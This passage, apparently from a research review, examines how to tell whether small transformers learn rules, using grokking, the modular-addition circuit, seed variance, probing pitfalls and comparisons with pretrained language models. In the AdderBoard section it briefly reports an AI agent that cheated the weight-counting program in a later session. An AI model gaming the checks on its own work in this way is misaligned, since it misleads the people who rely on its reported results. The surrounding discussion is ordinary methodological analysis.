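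The methods disagreed more sharply on a large collection of random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When the researchers set the counts themselves, the models' error on a symbol fell as it became more frequent. In the correlational data, the error rose up to about 250 occurrences, then fell. Someone relying on the correlation would have concluded that adding a few examples of a rare symbol makes a model worse at predicting it. The error probably rose because automata that rarely produce a symbol tend to be easier to learn.

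A third experiment kept the states and moves of one 40-state automaton fixed and changed only the probabilities. At a few states, the two estimates still differed by a factor of about ten when examples were scarce. The gap varied in size and direction between states, so the correlational estimates had no simple correction.

The intervention does not hold everything else constant. A string that must pass through a state more often may have to be longer or use neighboring moves more, so the estimates include these side effects. They do remove the differences between automata that biased the correlational method. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained networks of only one size and present the results as a demonstration of the method, so the exact curves are weak evidence about transformers in general. Applying the method to ordinary text would be harder, because someone would first have to label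 every place where a text uses the skill being studied.

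## Judging the trained model

A held-out score describes one model at one point in its training. Before concluding what transformers learn from certain data, the experimenter also has to check whether training lasted long enough, whether other runs end the same way, and whether the model's internal computation fits the procedure its answers suggest.

### Stopping too early

Grokking, a late rise in held-out accuracy, first appeared in experiments on small arithmetic tables. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on operations modulo 97, which keep only the remainder after division by 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input did not show its digits or size. In their best-known run, on modular division, the model fitted the training half of the table in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy hardly rose until about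 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. A test at 50,000 steps would therefore have suggested that the model had only memorized its training data.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the models were trained on 25–30% of the table. In that range, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make training roughly five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

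Some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, never generalized within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table in training. Power and colleagues say that these models had effectively just memorized. That is a fair description of the models at that point, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed that way, since the division model had barely begun to improve after the same number of steps. (The comparison is loose, because the division run left out weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step and usually speeds up generalization.)

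### The modular-addition circuit

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a model during the delay for addition modulo 113, where 100+50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly and learned the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

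The trained model places each number on circles like those that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in pretrained models. On the simplest circle, the angles for 100 and 50 add up to one full turn plus 37/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37.

A network has no direct way to add angles, but it can multiply and add their sines and cosines. For a circle with frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The model's first step turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers then combine them:

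cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This score is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The model used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at some frequencies scores low at others.

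Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the model. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing them with the formula left accuracy unchanged. The output layer uses ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

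Nobody can test this model on larger numbers, because it has no symbols for numbers above 112. The only new test cases are the 8,939 pairs it didn't see in training, and it gets nearly all of them right. Judging whether it learned the rule therefore depends partly on evidence about its internal procedure, whereas a model trained on ordinary addition can be tested on longer numbers.

The circuit also explains the delay. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit through training by measuring two losses: the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the model's output, and the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. If the model is looking up stored answers, removing the frequencies should hardly change its loss on the training examples.

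For the first 1,400 epochs, the model memorized the training examples without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it was switching from stored answers to the circuit. Removing the frequencies hurt performance more and more during this period, even on training examples, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the stored answers.

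So a model stopped at epoch 9,000 would look like a lookup table when tested on held-out pairs, even though it already contained most of the rule. The researchers could not predict when the jump would come, and they could make their measurements only because they already knew which frequencies the finished model used.

Training loss doesn't help decide when to stop training. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, with an unusual training rule that fixes the length of every step. Over a stretch of 7,500 steps chosen in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% in every run and the network kept answering every training pair correctly, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. A one-layer transformer trained in a similar way approached perfect held-out accuracy while its training loss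 rose.

### Stopping too late

A model can also lose what it has learned. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) kept training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 after they had generalized. With a newer training algorithm called Muon, held-out accuracy later fell below 95% under all nine combinations of settings they tried. The same happened in four of the seven combinations that had generalized with AdamW, the usual algorithm. In one run, accuracy fell from 100% to 19% within ten steps and recovered to 99.9% within another 300, so a single evaluation during the drop would have been badly misleading.

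Failed models often still contained the knowledge needed for the task. At five failed checkpoints, the researchers fitted a new output layer using only the training examples, and held-out accuracy returned to between 98.2% and 100%. The same procedure gave at most 1.1% on models that were still memorizing, so the new layer had not learned the task by itself. Rounding errors in the loss calculation contributed to these collapses, and correcting the errors prevented collapse in all five runs. In models with a normalization step, though, collapses happened even with an accurate loss, and a new output layer recovered between 3% and 94%.

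It is sensible to fix the training budget beforehand, save the model often, and report the whole curve. If one saved version has to represent the run, the experimenter should pick it using separate in-distribution examples. Picking it by its score on the hard test, as Cho and colleagues did with 200-digit sums, shows only whether training ever passed through a good solution.

### How many runs

The random seed can matter as much as the training time. If a share q of seeds leads to success, the chance that n runs all fail is

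(1 − q)ⁿ

If one seed in ten succeeds (q = 0.1), the chance that five runs all fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Five failures out of five are good evidence only against success rates above about 45%. Even at the best success rate of Charton and Kempe's multiplication models, 7 in 25, five runs would all fail about 19% of the time.

An average over training runs can hide differences between them. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports five runs of a state-space model, a relative of recurrent networks, on parity. Four scored about 0.73 and one scored 1.000, so the mean of 0.782 matches none of them. The perfect run matters most when asking whether training can find the rule, and the other four matter most when asking what training usually finds.

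This also affects claims about model size. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), runs on longer reversed sums tend either to succeed or to fail, with little in between. As models get wider or deeper, the share of successful runs grows gradually, but the most common outcome switches from failure to success at one particular size. A researcher who trains only one model per size would probably see a sudden jump and might take it for a threshold below which the rule cannot be learned.

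*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes experiments in which models were pretrained and then fine-tuned on a task, with the seed of each stage varied. In a grid of 7 pretraining seeds and 14 fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well models generalized, so repeating only fine-tuning would have hidden most of the variation. Another experiment combined the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data order of every other seed. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its weights did with other orders (correlation −0.12) nor how well its order did with other weights (0.02). The outcome seems to depend on the particular combination, not on the initial weights alone, so the only way to learn the success rate is to do complete runs.

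### The smallest ten-digit adders

Even a hundred failed training runs would not show that a transformer cannot represent the rule. Dimitris Papailiopoulos's AdderBoard contest clearly shows the difference between what a transformer can express and what it can learn. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. In one category they may set the weights by hand, so a working entry proves that the architecture can express addition. In the other, a general-purpose training algorithm has to find the weights. The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents for the smallest trained model, and they produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 weights.

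| | Weights set by design | Weights found by training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, April 2026 | 10 | 62 |
| Smallest reported | 5 | 57 |

The five-weight model comes from *Infinity Machine* (2026). An AI agent designed it in eight minutes for $1.05, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. In its next session, the agent cheated the program that counts the weights. The 57-weight model, from Zarechnev's *MicroAdder* (2026), also got every test sum right.

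These counts leave out much of what helps the models. The contest doesn't count fixed positional encodings, and it counts a reused weight only once. Zarechnev's model also gets reversed digits and column labels like those of Cho and colleagues. The gap between the two columns depends on which hand-coded model is used for comparison. Zarechnev's model is 1.43 times the size of the 40-weight model he compared it with, but more than 11 times the size of the five-weight model. Each record shows only that some model of that size works, so the records in both columns could still fall.

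The 99% pass mark is also lenient, since the heuristic that looks only three columns back for a carry would meet it. Even a perfect score on 10,000 random sums would not be conclusive, because a heuristic that looks five columns back would achieve one about 80% of the time. The ten extra test sums, which include the longest possible carries, rule out this second heuristic.

Zarechnev's 75-weight model learned to add with only about one random seed in ten. His earlier curriculum made 30% of the examples rich in carries and removed the extra carries whenever accuracy rose. Accuracy then fell again, so the curriculum kept adding and removing them. He then raised the share to 80% early in training and reduced it to zero on a fixed schedule. With this new curriculum, a 74-weight model learned to add in all three runs.

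He describes this as a rise from about 10% to 100% of seeds. The rate almost certainly went up, because if it had stayed the same, successes would be distributed this way by chance only about 1.4% of the time. But a true rate of 37% would still produce three successes out of three 5% of the time, so "100%" is an overstatement. Since the share of carries, the schedule and the model all changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

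A technique that failed in one design could work in another. Sharing one set of normalization weights throughout failed in a 170-weight model but worked in a 74-weight one.

### Values a model holds but does not use

A model may pass the held-out test in most runs and contain the intermediate results of the task's textbook procedure. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows why this isn't enough to conclude that the model uses that procedure.

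Their models had to give one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D, counting from zero on the right, is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In base 7, for example, 500 is 1313. To get the digit at position 2, one computes 7² = 49, then 500/49 ≈ 10.2, rounds down to 10, and takes the remainder after division by 7, which is 3.

The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, holding out combinations of certain numbers with certain bases. Average held-out accuracy was 99.83%, and two of the three models were perfect. The researchers then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a value from the model's internal vectors. At the token for D, the probes recovered Bᴰ essentially perfectly and the quotient N/Bᴰ very well (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect). These results look just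 like what the textbook procedure would produce.

The probes also worked quite well on the same networks before any training. Random weights mix the inputs in so many ways that a linear formula can often pick out a useful combination. A probe's success can therefore come partly from the architecture and the data format.

A causal test settled whether the model uses the quotient that probes found at the D token. The researchers ran the model on one problem but replaced the information that the answer positions received from the D token with information from the D token of a second problem. If those positions were using the quotient, a second problem with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did one with a different B. When only D differed, the model gave the second problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore take D from that token,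 not the quotient. A wider search suggested that the model carries information about N, B and D along mostly separate routes and combines it only where it writes the answer.

The model may still have the rule. It may well do the division at the answer positions, and Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there. They ruled out one way of carrying out the textbook procedure, which the probes alone would have seemed to confirm.

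The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has no clean procedure because one analysis finds none. Models that had learned multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, unlike the few that Nanda and colleagues found for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of analysis. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each nonzero number is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and take the fifth power of 3, which is 5. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, the model's internal states show a few clear frequencies, as with addition. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the two tasks are the same apart from the names of the symbols.

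Successful models don't all need to have the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work found different circuits for modular addition when the training settings changed.

### Testing the measurement on a lookup table

An internal measurement can also supply a rule that the model never learned. Janati and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that cannot have learned to add, because it is only a table of the 3,830 training answers modulo 113. It gives every possible answer a score of zero on any other pair, so it gets about 0.9% of the 8,939 held-out pairs right, which is chance.

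They then applied a common filter, which keeps only the frequency components that depend on a+b. The table now scored 100%.

The filter is equivalent to averaging the model's output over all pairs with the same sum. For example, 113 pairs have the sum 5, including 1+4 and 6+112, and about 34 of them are in the training data. The table gives the answer 5 a score of 1 for those pairs and gives every answer 0 for the rest. Averaging over all 113 pairs gives 5 a score of about 0.3 and every other answer 0, so each held-out pair gets the right answer from the training pairs. The researcher who chose the filter supplied the knowledge of which pairs belong together.

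Nanda and colleagues found that their modular-addition model still works when only five frequencies are left. But a lookup table scores 100% with only one frequency left if it is adjusted for how often each answer occurs in training, so this finding is weak evidence for the circuit by itself. So is the gradual improvement of the filtered output before the jump. Their other measurement is better evidence, because their model got worse on its training examples when it lost only five frequencies, whereas a lookup table still gets all its training examples right after the filter has removed every component that depends on a+b. The neuron replacements also support the circuit, and the strongest support is the model's high accuracy on unseen pairs with no filter.

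Janati and colleagues also corrected the measurement by averaging, for each held-out pair, only over other held-out pairs with the same sum. This prevented the table from contributing to the score, but five trained models still scored between 98% and 100% shortly before their collapse.

Before relying on any internal measurement, the experimenter can check it with little effort by applying it to an untrained network and to a model that has certainly memorized its training data, such as one trained on random answers, as in Maltoni and Ferrara. If either gets a high score, the measurement can't show that a model has learned a rule.

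### Outcomes and verdicts

| Outcome | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|
| The model fits its training data, and held-out accuracy is at chance when training stops soon afterwards | None yet |
| The same after long training with many seeds | Memorization, for this architecture, data and training method |
| Every trained model fails, but hand-set weights solve the task | Expressible, not shown to be learnable |
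| A few seeds succeed and most fail | Learnable, but not what training usually finds |
| Held-out accuracy is high, except on a class of inputs that a rival predicted | A heuristic |
| Probes find the intermediate values, but swapping them leaves the answer unchanged | The model does not use them at that point; the rule remains possible |
| An internal measurement gives a high score, and a lookup table gets the same | None |
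| Most seeds succeed wherever the rivals would fail, and internal changes alter the answers as the proposed procedure predicts | The rule, within the tested domain |

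## The same tasks in small models and pretrained language models

Even a well-supported conclusion applies only to the models the experimenter trained. To find out whether it also holds for pretrained language models, researchers have to test both kinds of model on the same task. They have done this with formal languages, graphs, addition, learning from examples in a prompt, longer inputs and new combinations of words. The results agree only in part, and some disagreements come from how the researchers set up the comparison.

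### One suite of tasks for both kinds of model

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* makes the broadest comparison. The researchers trained four-layer transformers from scratch on one task at a time, with up to 65,536 distinct examples, and tested them on new inputs of 8 to 256 items, such as bits or graph points. They gave the same tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and showed three solved examples, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

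Guessing works better on some tasks than on others, so the researchers rescaled most accuracies:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A task counted as solved if at least one model got 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy at the largest size, which was 256 items for the small models and 128 for the language models. Chance is the accuracy of the best constant answer, so solving a balanced yes-or-no task takes 95% correct answers.

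| Task | Small models | Language models, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | Solved | Solved |
| Majority | Solved | Not solved |
| Indexing: return the symbol at a given position | Solved | Not solved |
| Induction: find the last symbol's previous occurrence and return what followed it | Solved | Not solved |
| Edge existence: is a given link in the list? | Not solved | Solved |
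| Parity | Not solved | Not solved |
| Binary addition | Not solved | Not solved |
| Does a path join two points? | Not solved | Not solved |

The paper grades small models and pretrained language models on 17 types of task. The grades agree on 11, but on ten of these both kinds of model failed, which is weak evidence of similarity because models can fail for different reasons. The language models failed 15 of the 17 types, so their grades are also a poor test of theory. Always predicting failure would match more of these grades than C-RASP, the most accurate of the seven theories compared, which matches 12.

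The small models and the language models both failed at parity, but their failures must have at least partly different causes. On eight-bit strings, the small models got only 50–59% of their training examples right, even with the largest training set, although only 256 such strings exist. They had not even memorized the answers, so the problem lay in training. Training lasted only 2,048 steps, and Power and colleagues' models sometimes needed hundreds of times as many to generalize. The language models, by contrast, had no training on the task beyond whatever their text contained.

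The language models had some success on majority and indexing with short inputs but failed as the inputs grew. This doesn't show that a large transformer cannot learn these tasks in a single pass, because the language models were given only three examples, while the small models were trained on thousands.

The reverse result, on edge existence, also depends on training. The small models failed when only the final answer counted towards the loss. The researchers then put the question before the list of links and labeled each link as matching the question or not. With these changes, the small models solved every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. A small transformer can learn the lookup, although the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

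When the researchers let GPT-5 reason before answering the same prompts, it solved most tasks up to the largest size, including majority, parity and finding paths in graphs. It still failed on brackets, on binary addition and on checking whether the bits at three given positions were all 1. It probably failed on brackets because of the answer format, which required listing every legal next symbol after each of up to 257 prefixes of a string. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of its responses ran out of space, depending on the format, but excluding these would not have changed the grade.

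So the small models' results were poor predictors of how GPT-5 performed with reasoning, and only partly predicted how language models performed without reasoning. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better even in a single pass.

### Number representations learned from text

Two models can also give mostly the same answers but compute them differently. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights, to add two numbers from 0 to 260. The questions were short sentences, and each number was a single token. The model got 99.74% of held-out sums right. The same network, trained from random weights on the same sums, got 94.44%.

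The researchers measured which answers each layer of the pretrained model favored. For 15+93, one layer favored even numbers and others favored numbers ending in 8, while most of the MLP layers gave more weight to numbers close to 108. Only 108 meets all three conditions. The researchers call the underlying patterns Fourier features because they repeat at regular intervals along the number line, here mainly every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Removing the patterns with short intervals from all the attention and MLP outputs cut accuracy to 27.1%. Removing those with long intervals, which give the answer's rough size, cut it to 5.9%.

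The network trained from scratch had no prominent short-interval patterns. It seemed to estimate only the size of the answer, and it was often off by one. Its method therefore differed from the pretrained model's.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the difference to the vectors that represent the number tokens. When they trained GPT-2-small (124 million weights) from scratch on the same task, it got only 53.95% of the test sums right. They then trained it again from random values, except for the token vectors, which they took from the pretrained model and kept fixed. This version got 100% right in each of five runs.

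This is strong evidence that the pretrained vectors already contain useful knowledge about numbers. But the two models also differed in whether training could alter their vectors, which it could do only in the first. A third model with fixed random vectors would have separated the two effects. The researchers also stopped training once accuracy had levelled off, and experiments on grokking show that a model can improve long after that.

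Models can still learn Fourier features without text. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer model learned them from scratch on addition modulo 113, where the numbers wrap around in a circle. Small models can also learn to add without text, as Maltoni and Ferrara's did, but theirs received the numbers digit by digit. When each number is one token, nothing in the input shows that 93 and 103 end in the same digit. A model trained from scratch has to learn this from the sums, whereas a pretrained model has already learned it from text.

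Later work supports the findings about pretrained models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar repeating patterns in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models. Zeng and colleagues found that English pretraining helps a model learn about zero, which also fits the idea that text helps with arithmetic, though they didn't look for these patterns.

All the addition errors that Zhou and colleagues observed in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, so they suggest that commercial models use the same method. This is weak evidence, because a model that adds column by column and drops a carry into the tens is also off by exactly 10.

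### Learning from examples in the prompt

In the addition experiments, both kinds of model learned by changing their weights. A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether small and pretrained models generalize from such examples in the same way.

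Suppose a prompt labels a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "fep", and the model has to label a blue circle. Color alone explains all three labels, so a model that relies on color will answer "fep". A model that compares whole items should choose each label about half the time, because the blue circle is as similar to the red circle, which has the same shape, as it is to the blue square, which has the same color.

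Chan and colleagues call the first approach rule-based and the second exemplar-based. This is a loose use of "rule", because the examples don't determine which answer is right. The test shows how a model tends to generalize, not whether it makes mistakes.

The small transformers received pairs of random vectors instead of colors and shapes. When the labels stayed fixed throughout training, the models stored them in their weights, and their generalization was completely rule-based. When the labels changed from one sequence to the next, the models had to get them from 12 labeled items, and their generalization was completely exemplar-based.

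A pretrained model with 70 billion weights, tested on words for colors and shapes, was partly rule-based when it learned from the prompt. It was already biased toward color, so the researchers measured how much more often it chose each feature when that feature explained the labels than in a control where neither feature explained them better. This increase was smaller at 7 billion weights and nearly absent at 1 billion. The results for the small models trained from scratch therefore matched those for the smallest language model but not the largest.

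Changing the training data made the small models more rule-based, but adding layers or attention heads did not. After Chan and colleagues trained a small model on sequences whose correct answers depended on a single feature, it also relied on a single feature in new sequences. They suggest that ordinary language has a similar effect because it contains many regularities that depend on a few features.

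The experiment shows that training data can produce the difference, but not that ordinary text produced it in the language models. The small model had practiced the exact type of problem in the test, whereas the language models presumably had not. The explanation also doesn't account for why only the larger language models developed the rule-based tendency. The trend across three sizes suggests that current models, which are much more capable than those in this 2022 study, would be more rule-based, but that is an extrapolation.

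### Passing length generalization between tasks

Results from small and pretrained models agreed more closely in *Extrapolation by Association*. Its small models learned to add longer numbers when they also trained on longer examples of a related task. The researchers found the same effect on arithmetic and string tasks in SmolLM-360M, a 360-million-weight language model pretrained on text and code.

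When the small models trained on additions of up to 16 digits and a related task of up to 32, their accuracy on additions beyond 32 digits stayed low. So the related task extended the range of lengths they could add, but they did not learn a procedure that works for all lengths. The related task had the strongest effect when the training lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two.

A control showed that long inputs alone are not enough. When the longer task was to copy the first of the two numbers, neither the small models nor SmolLM learned to add longer numbers. The models seem to need a second task that uses similar steps.

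Measurements inside the small models support this explanation. The researchers replaced the output of each attention head with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. As training went on, addition generalized better when addition and subtraction depended on the same heads. This is only a correlation, but it did not appear with the copying task.

They then tested whether pretraining could replace the related task. They took versions of SmolLM saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining and trained each further on short reversed additions or small mazes. Versions saved later in pretraining did better on longer additions and larger mazes. Before this extra training, the model got almost none of the reversed additions right, and the symbols for the maze points were new to it.

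The saved versions trained for different lengths of time on the same kinds of text. The improvement could therefore come from code, from numbers in the text or from generally better use of attention. Finding out would require pretraining otherwise identical models with and without each kind of text. The transfer was also unreliable. Small models that differed only in their initial weights gave noticeably different results, and accuracy on the longer additions went up and down during training.

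### New words in familiar sentences

Pretraining can also invalidate a held-out split, because the model may already have seen the cases that the experimenter kept out. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether models can use words in new roles when translating English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" appears in training only as part of a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", but in the test it appears as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog".

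This split cleanly separates training from test data for a model trained from scratch, but a pretrained model has almost certainly seen sentences in which somebody sees a hedgehog. Extra examples can help even when they show a word only in its familiar role. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of training examples for each such word from one to 100, all three models they trained from scratch did much better on new uses of familiar words.

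Pretraining seemed to help greatly at first. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that T5-base, a model with about 220 million weights, scored 32% on *COGS* when trained from scratch and 83% when pretrained.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tested how much of the pretrained model's score came from the words having appeared in its pretraining data. When they replaced words like "hedgehog" with invented strings such as "bahufowu", the score fell to 64–69%. When they instead replaced each word with a new token whose vector had not been used in pretraining, the score fell to 32% with random starting vectors and to 6% with starting vectors near the average of the existing ones.

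The researchers also tested the words in new sentences where they kept the role they had in training. Comparing the two scores shows what the model found difficult:

| How pretrained T5-base received the words | New role | Role seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 96% | 97% |
| Invented letter strings | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random vectors | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, vectors near the average | 7% | 38% |

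With letter strings, the model did about as well in the new role as in the familiar one, so its lower score seems to come from trouble with the strings themselves rather than with moving a word to a new role. With random vectors, the scores for the two roles differ by more than 40 points, which is much better evidence that the original score overstated the model's ability to combine words in new ways.

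Kim and colleagues also compared versions of a smaller network, T5-small, with and without pretraining, using new tokens with random vectors. The network trained from scratch scored 75%, while the fully pretrained one scored 28%. They conclude that more pretraining makes the problem worse, but the trend is uneven. The score fell to 52% after pretraining on 50 million tokens, rose to 79% at 100 million and was still 72% at a billion. The fully pretrained model had trained on a thousand times more text than the billion-token version, from a different source.

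*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the letter-string test to two other datasets. One contains geography questions written by people, and the other, SCAN, contains generated commands such as "turn left after jump twice". Replacing words with letter strings sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch. The result for models trained from scratch is expected, since "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally unfamiliar to a model with random weights. It is still a useful control because it shows that the strings did not make the task harder in general.

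However, prior exposure to the words can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining. Orhan also tested a model that had learned only to translate German into French. It scored 83% on *COGS*, compared with 63% for the same network trained from scratch, although its pretraining data contained no English. A model pretrained mostly on program code also scored 83%. These models must have learned something more general than how particular English words are used.

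Orhan also found that a network pretrained on protein sequences scored 16%, half the score of the same network trained from scratch. Orhan took this to suggest that pretraining helps only if its data resemble the task. But the pretrained network also had to learn new vectors for all its English tokens, which may partly explain its low score. Kim and colleagues later found that new vectors can badly lower a pretrained model's score even when its pretraining data were English.

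Both kinds of model have trouble with new sentence structures. The original T5-base got 96% of the cases with familiar structures right, so most of its errors on *COGS* came from new ones. Kim and Linzen's models also generalized poorly to more deeply nested sentences. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, a later reassessment by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, describes one *COGS* task that models generally solve and another on which no model of the time made any progress.

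Pretrained models also differ greatly from one another. In one SCAN test, the command "jump" appears in training only on its own, and the model must then carry out longer commands that contain it. Sun and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy for the pretrained model T5, 0.4% for BART, which is also pretrained, and 0.1% for a transformer trained from scratch. A comparison using only one of the pretrained models could therefore suggest that pretraining helps greatly or hardly at all, depending on which model was used.

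The choice of dataset matters just as much. Sun and colleagues ranked six types of model, some pretrained and some not, on 18 tests. The rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.76 when they repeated the same test with other seeds. Rankings from tests written by people correlated fairly well with each other (0.54) but poorly with rankings from generated tests (0.19). A ranking of six models is rough, though the averages cover 153 pairs of tests.

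### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from unequal training, because the small models in the suite of formal tasks were trained on each task and the language models were not. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. GPT-J and Phi-2 could not do the addition task without solved examples in the prompt, while the smaller GPT-2-XL became almost perfect after training on it. Training an open language model on majority or indexing would show whether training has a similar effect on those tasks.

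Tokenization is another likely cause. In the indexing task, the small models had a separate token for each position number and learned during training which place in the input each token referred to. The language models received the position as a number in a sentence, had no numbered list to follow, and had to find the right letter in a long row. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* lists tokenization as a possible cause but does not vary it. Training a small model on the language models' prompts, with one of their tokenizers, would be a simple test.

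Pretrained models also bring representations learned from text, which can help or hurt. They helped with addition because the vectors for numbers already reflected size and last digit. They seem to have hurt in the experiments with new tokens, probably because the later layers had learned to work with the vectors of familiar words. About 97% of the models' answers to the relevant questions contained at least one new token, so the models could produce them, but the answers were usually wrong. The later layers' reliance on familiar vectors doesn't fully explain this, because starting the new tokens near the average of the existing vectors gave much worse results than starting them at random, even though vectors near the average should have been easier to work with. Perhaps 21 new tokens that all started near the same point were hard to tell apart.

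A language model also learns thousands of tasks at once, which can leave it with too little practice at any one of them. The small models trained to compare countries, for instance, never learned to do so when comparisons made up only 0.01% of their data. But related tasks can support each other, as they did for longer additions. Both effects can occur in the same model, so knowing that a model trained on many tasks isn't enough to predict whether it will do better or worse than a small one. Experimenters can study these effects in small models by adding tasks one at a time.

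The clearest evidence is about reasoning before answering, because GPT-5 received the same prompts with and without it. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and it can use what it has already written. With parity, for example, it can keep a running answer instead of combining all the bits in one pass. Vompa and Tammet found that small models also benefit from writing out their steps on logic problems, and Pruthi and colleagues found the same with letter substitutions. A small model that answers immediately is therefore a poor comparison for a language model that reasons first, and one that writes out its steps would be fairer.

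## Inferring from small models to language models

Researchers may conclude from experiments on small models that a language model could learn a skill (a possibility claim) or that it could not (an impossibility claim). They may also infer what procedure it uses (a mechanism claim) or how often and how well it succeeds (a frequency claim). The same experiment can be strong evidence for one kind of claim and almost no evidence for another.

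### DataAlchemy and the reasoning "mirage"

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses small models to draw an unusually broad conclusion about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In the paper's test environment, DataAlchemy, a model receives a short string of letters and the names of two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to write the string after the first operation, then the name of the remaining operation, and then the final string.

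Two operations, F1 and F2, make four ordered pairs. A model trained from scratch on three of these pairs and tested on the fourth, F2 followed by F2, got the complete response right 0.01% of the time, compared with 100% on the pairs it had trained on. The result was the same when the held-out pair was F1 followed by F1.

The model wrote the intermediate steps correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think it finished the problem as it would have finished the most similar pair from training. The few correct answers fit this explanation. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, so applying the wrong operation to such a string still gives the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property, which rounds to the reported accuracy of 0.01%. The model therefore seems to have used one heuristic consistently and been right only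 by coincidence.

Other changes reduced accuracy just as much. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of three or five letters right, and in one example it gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

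They also offer a theorem in support:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

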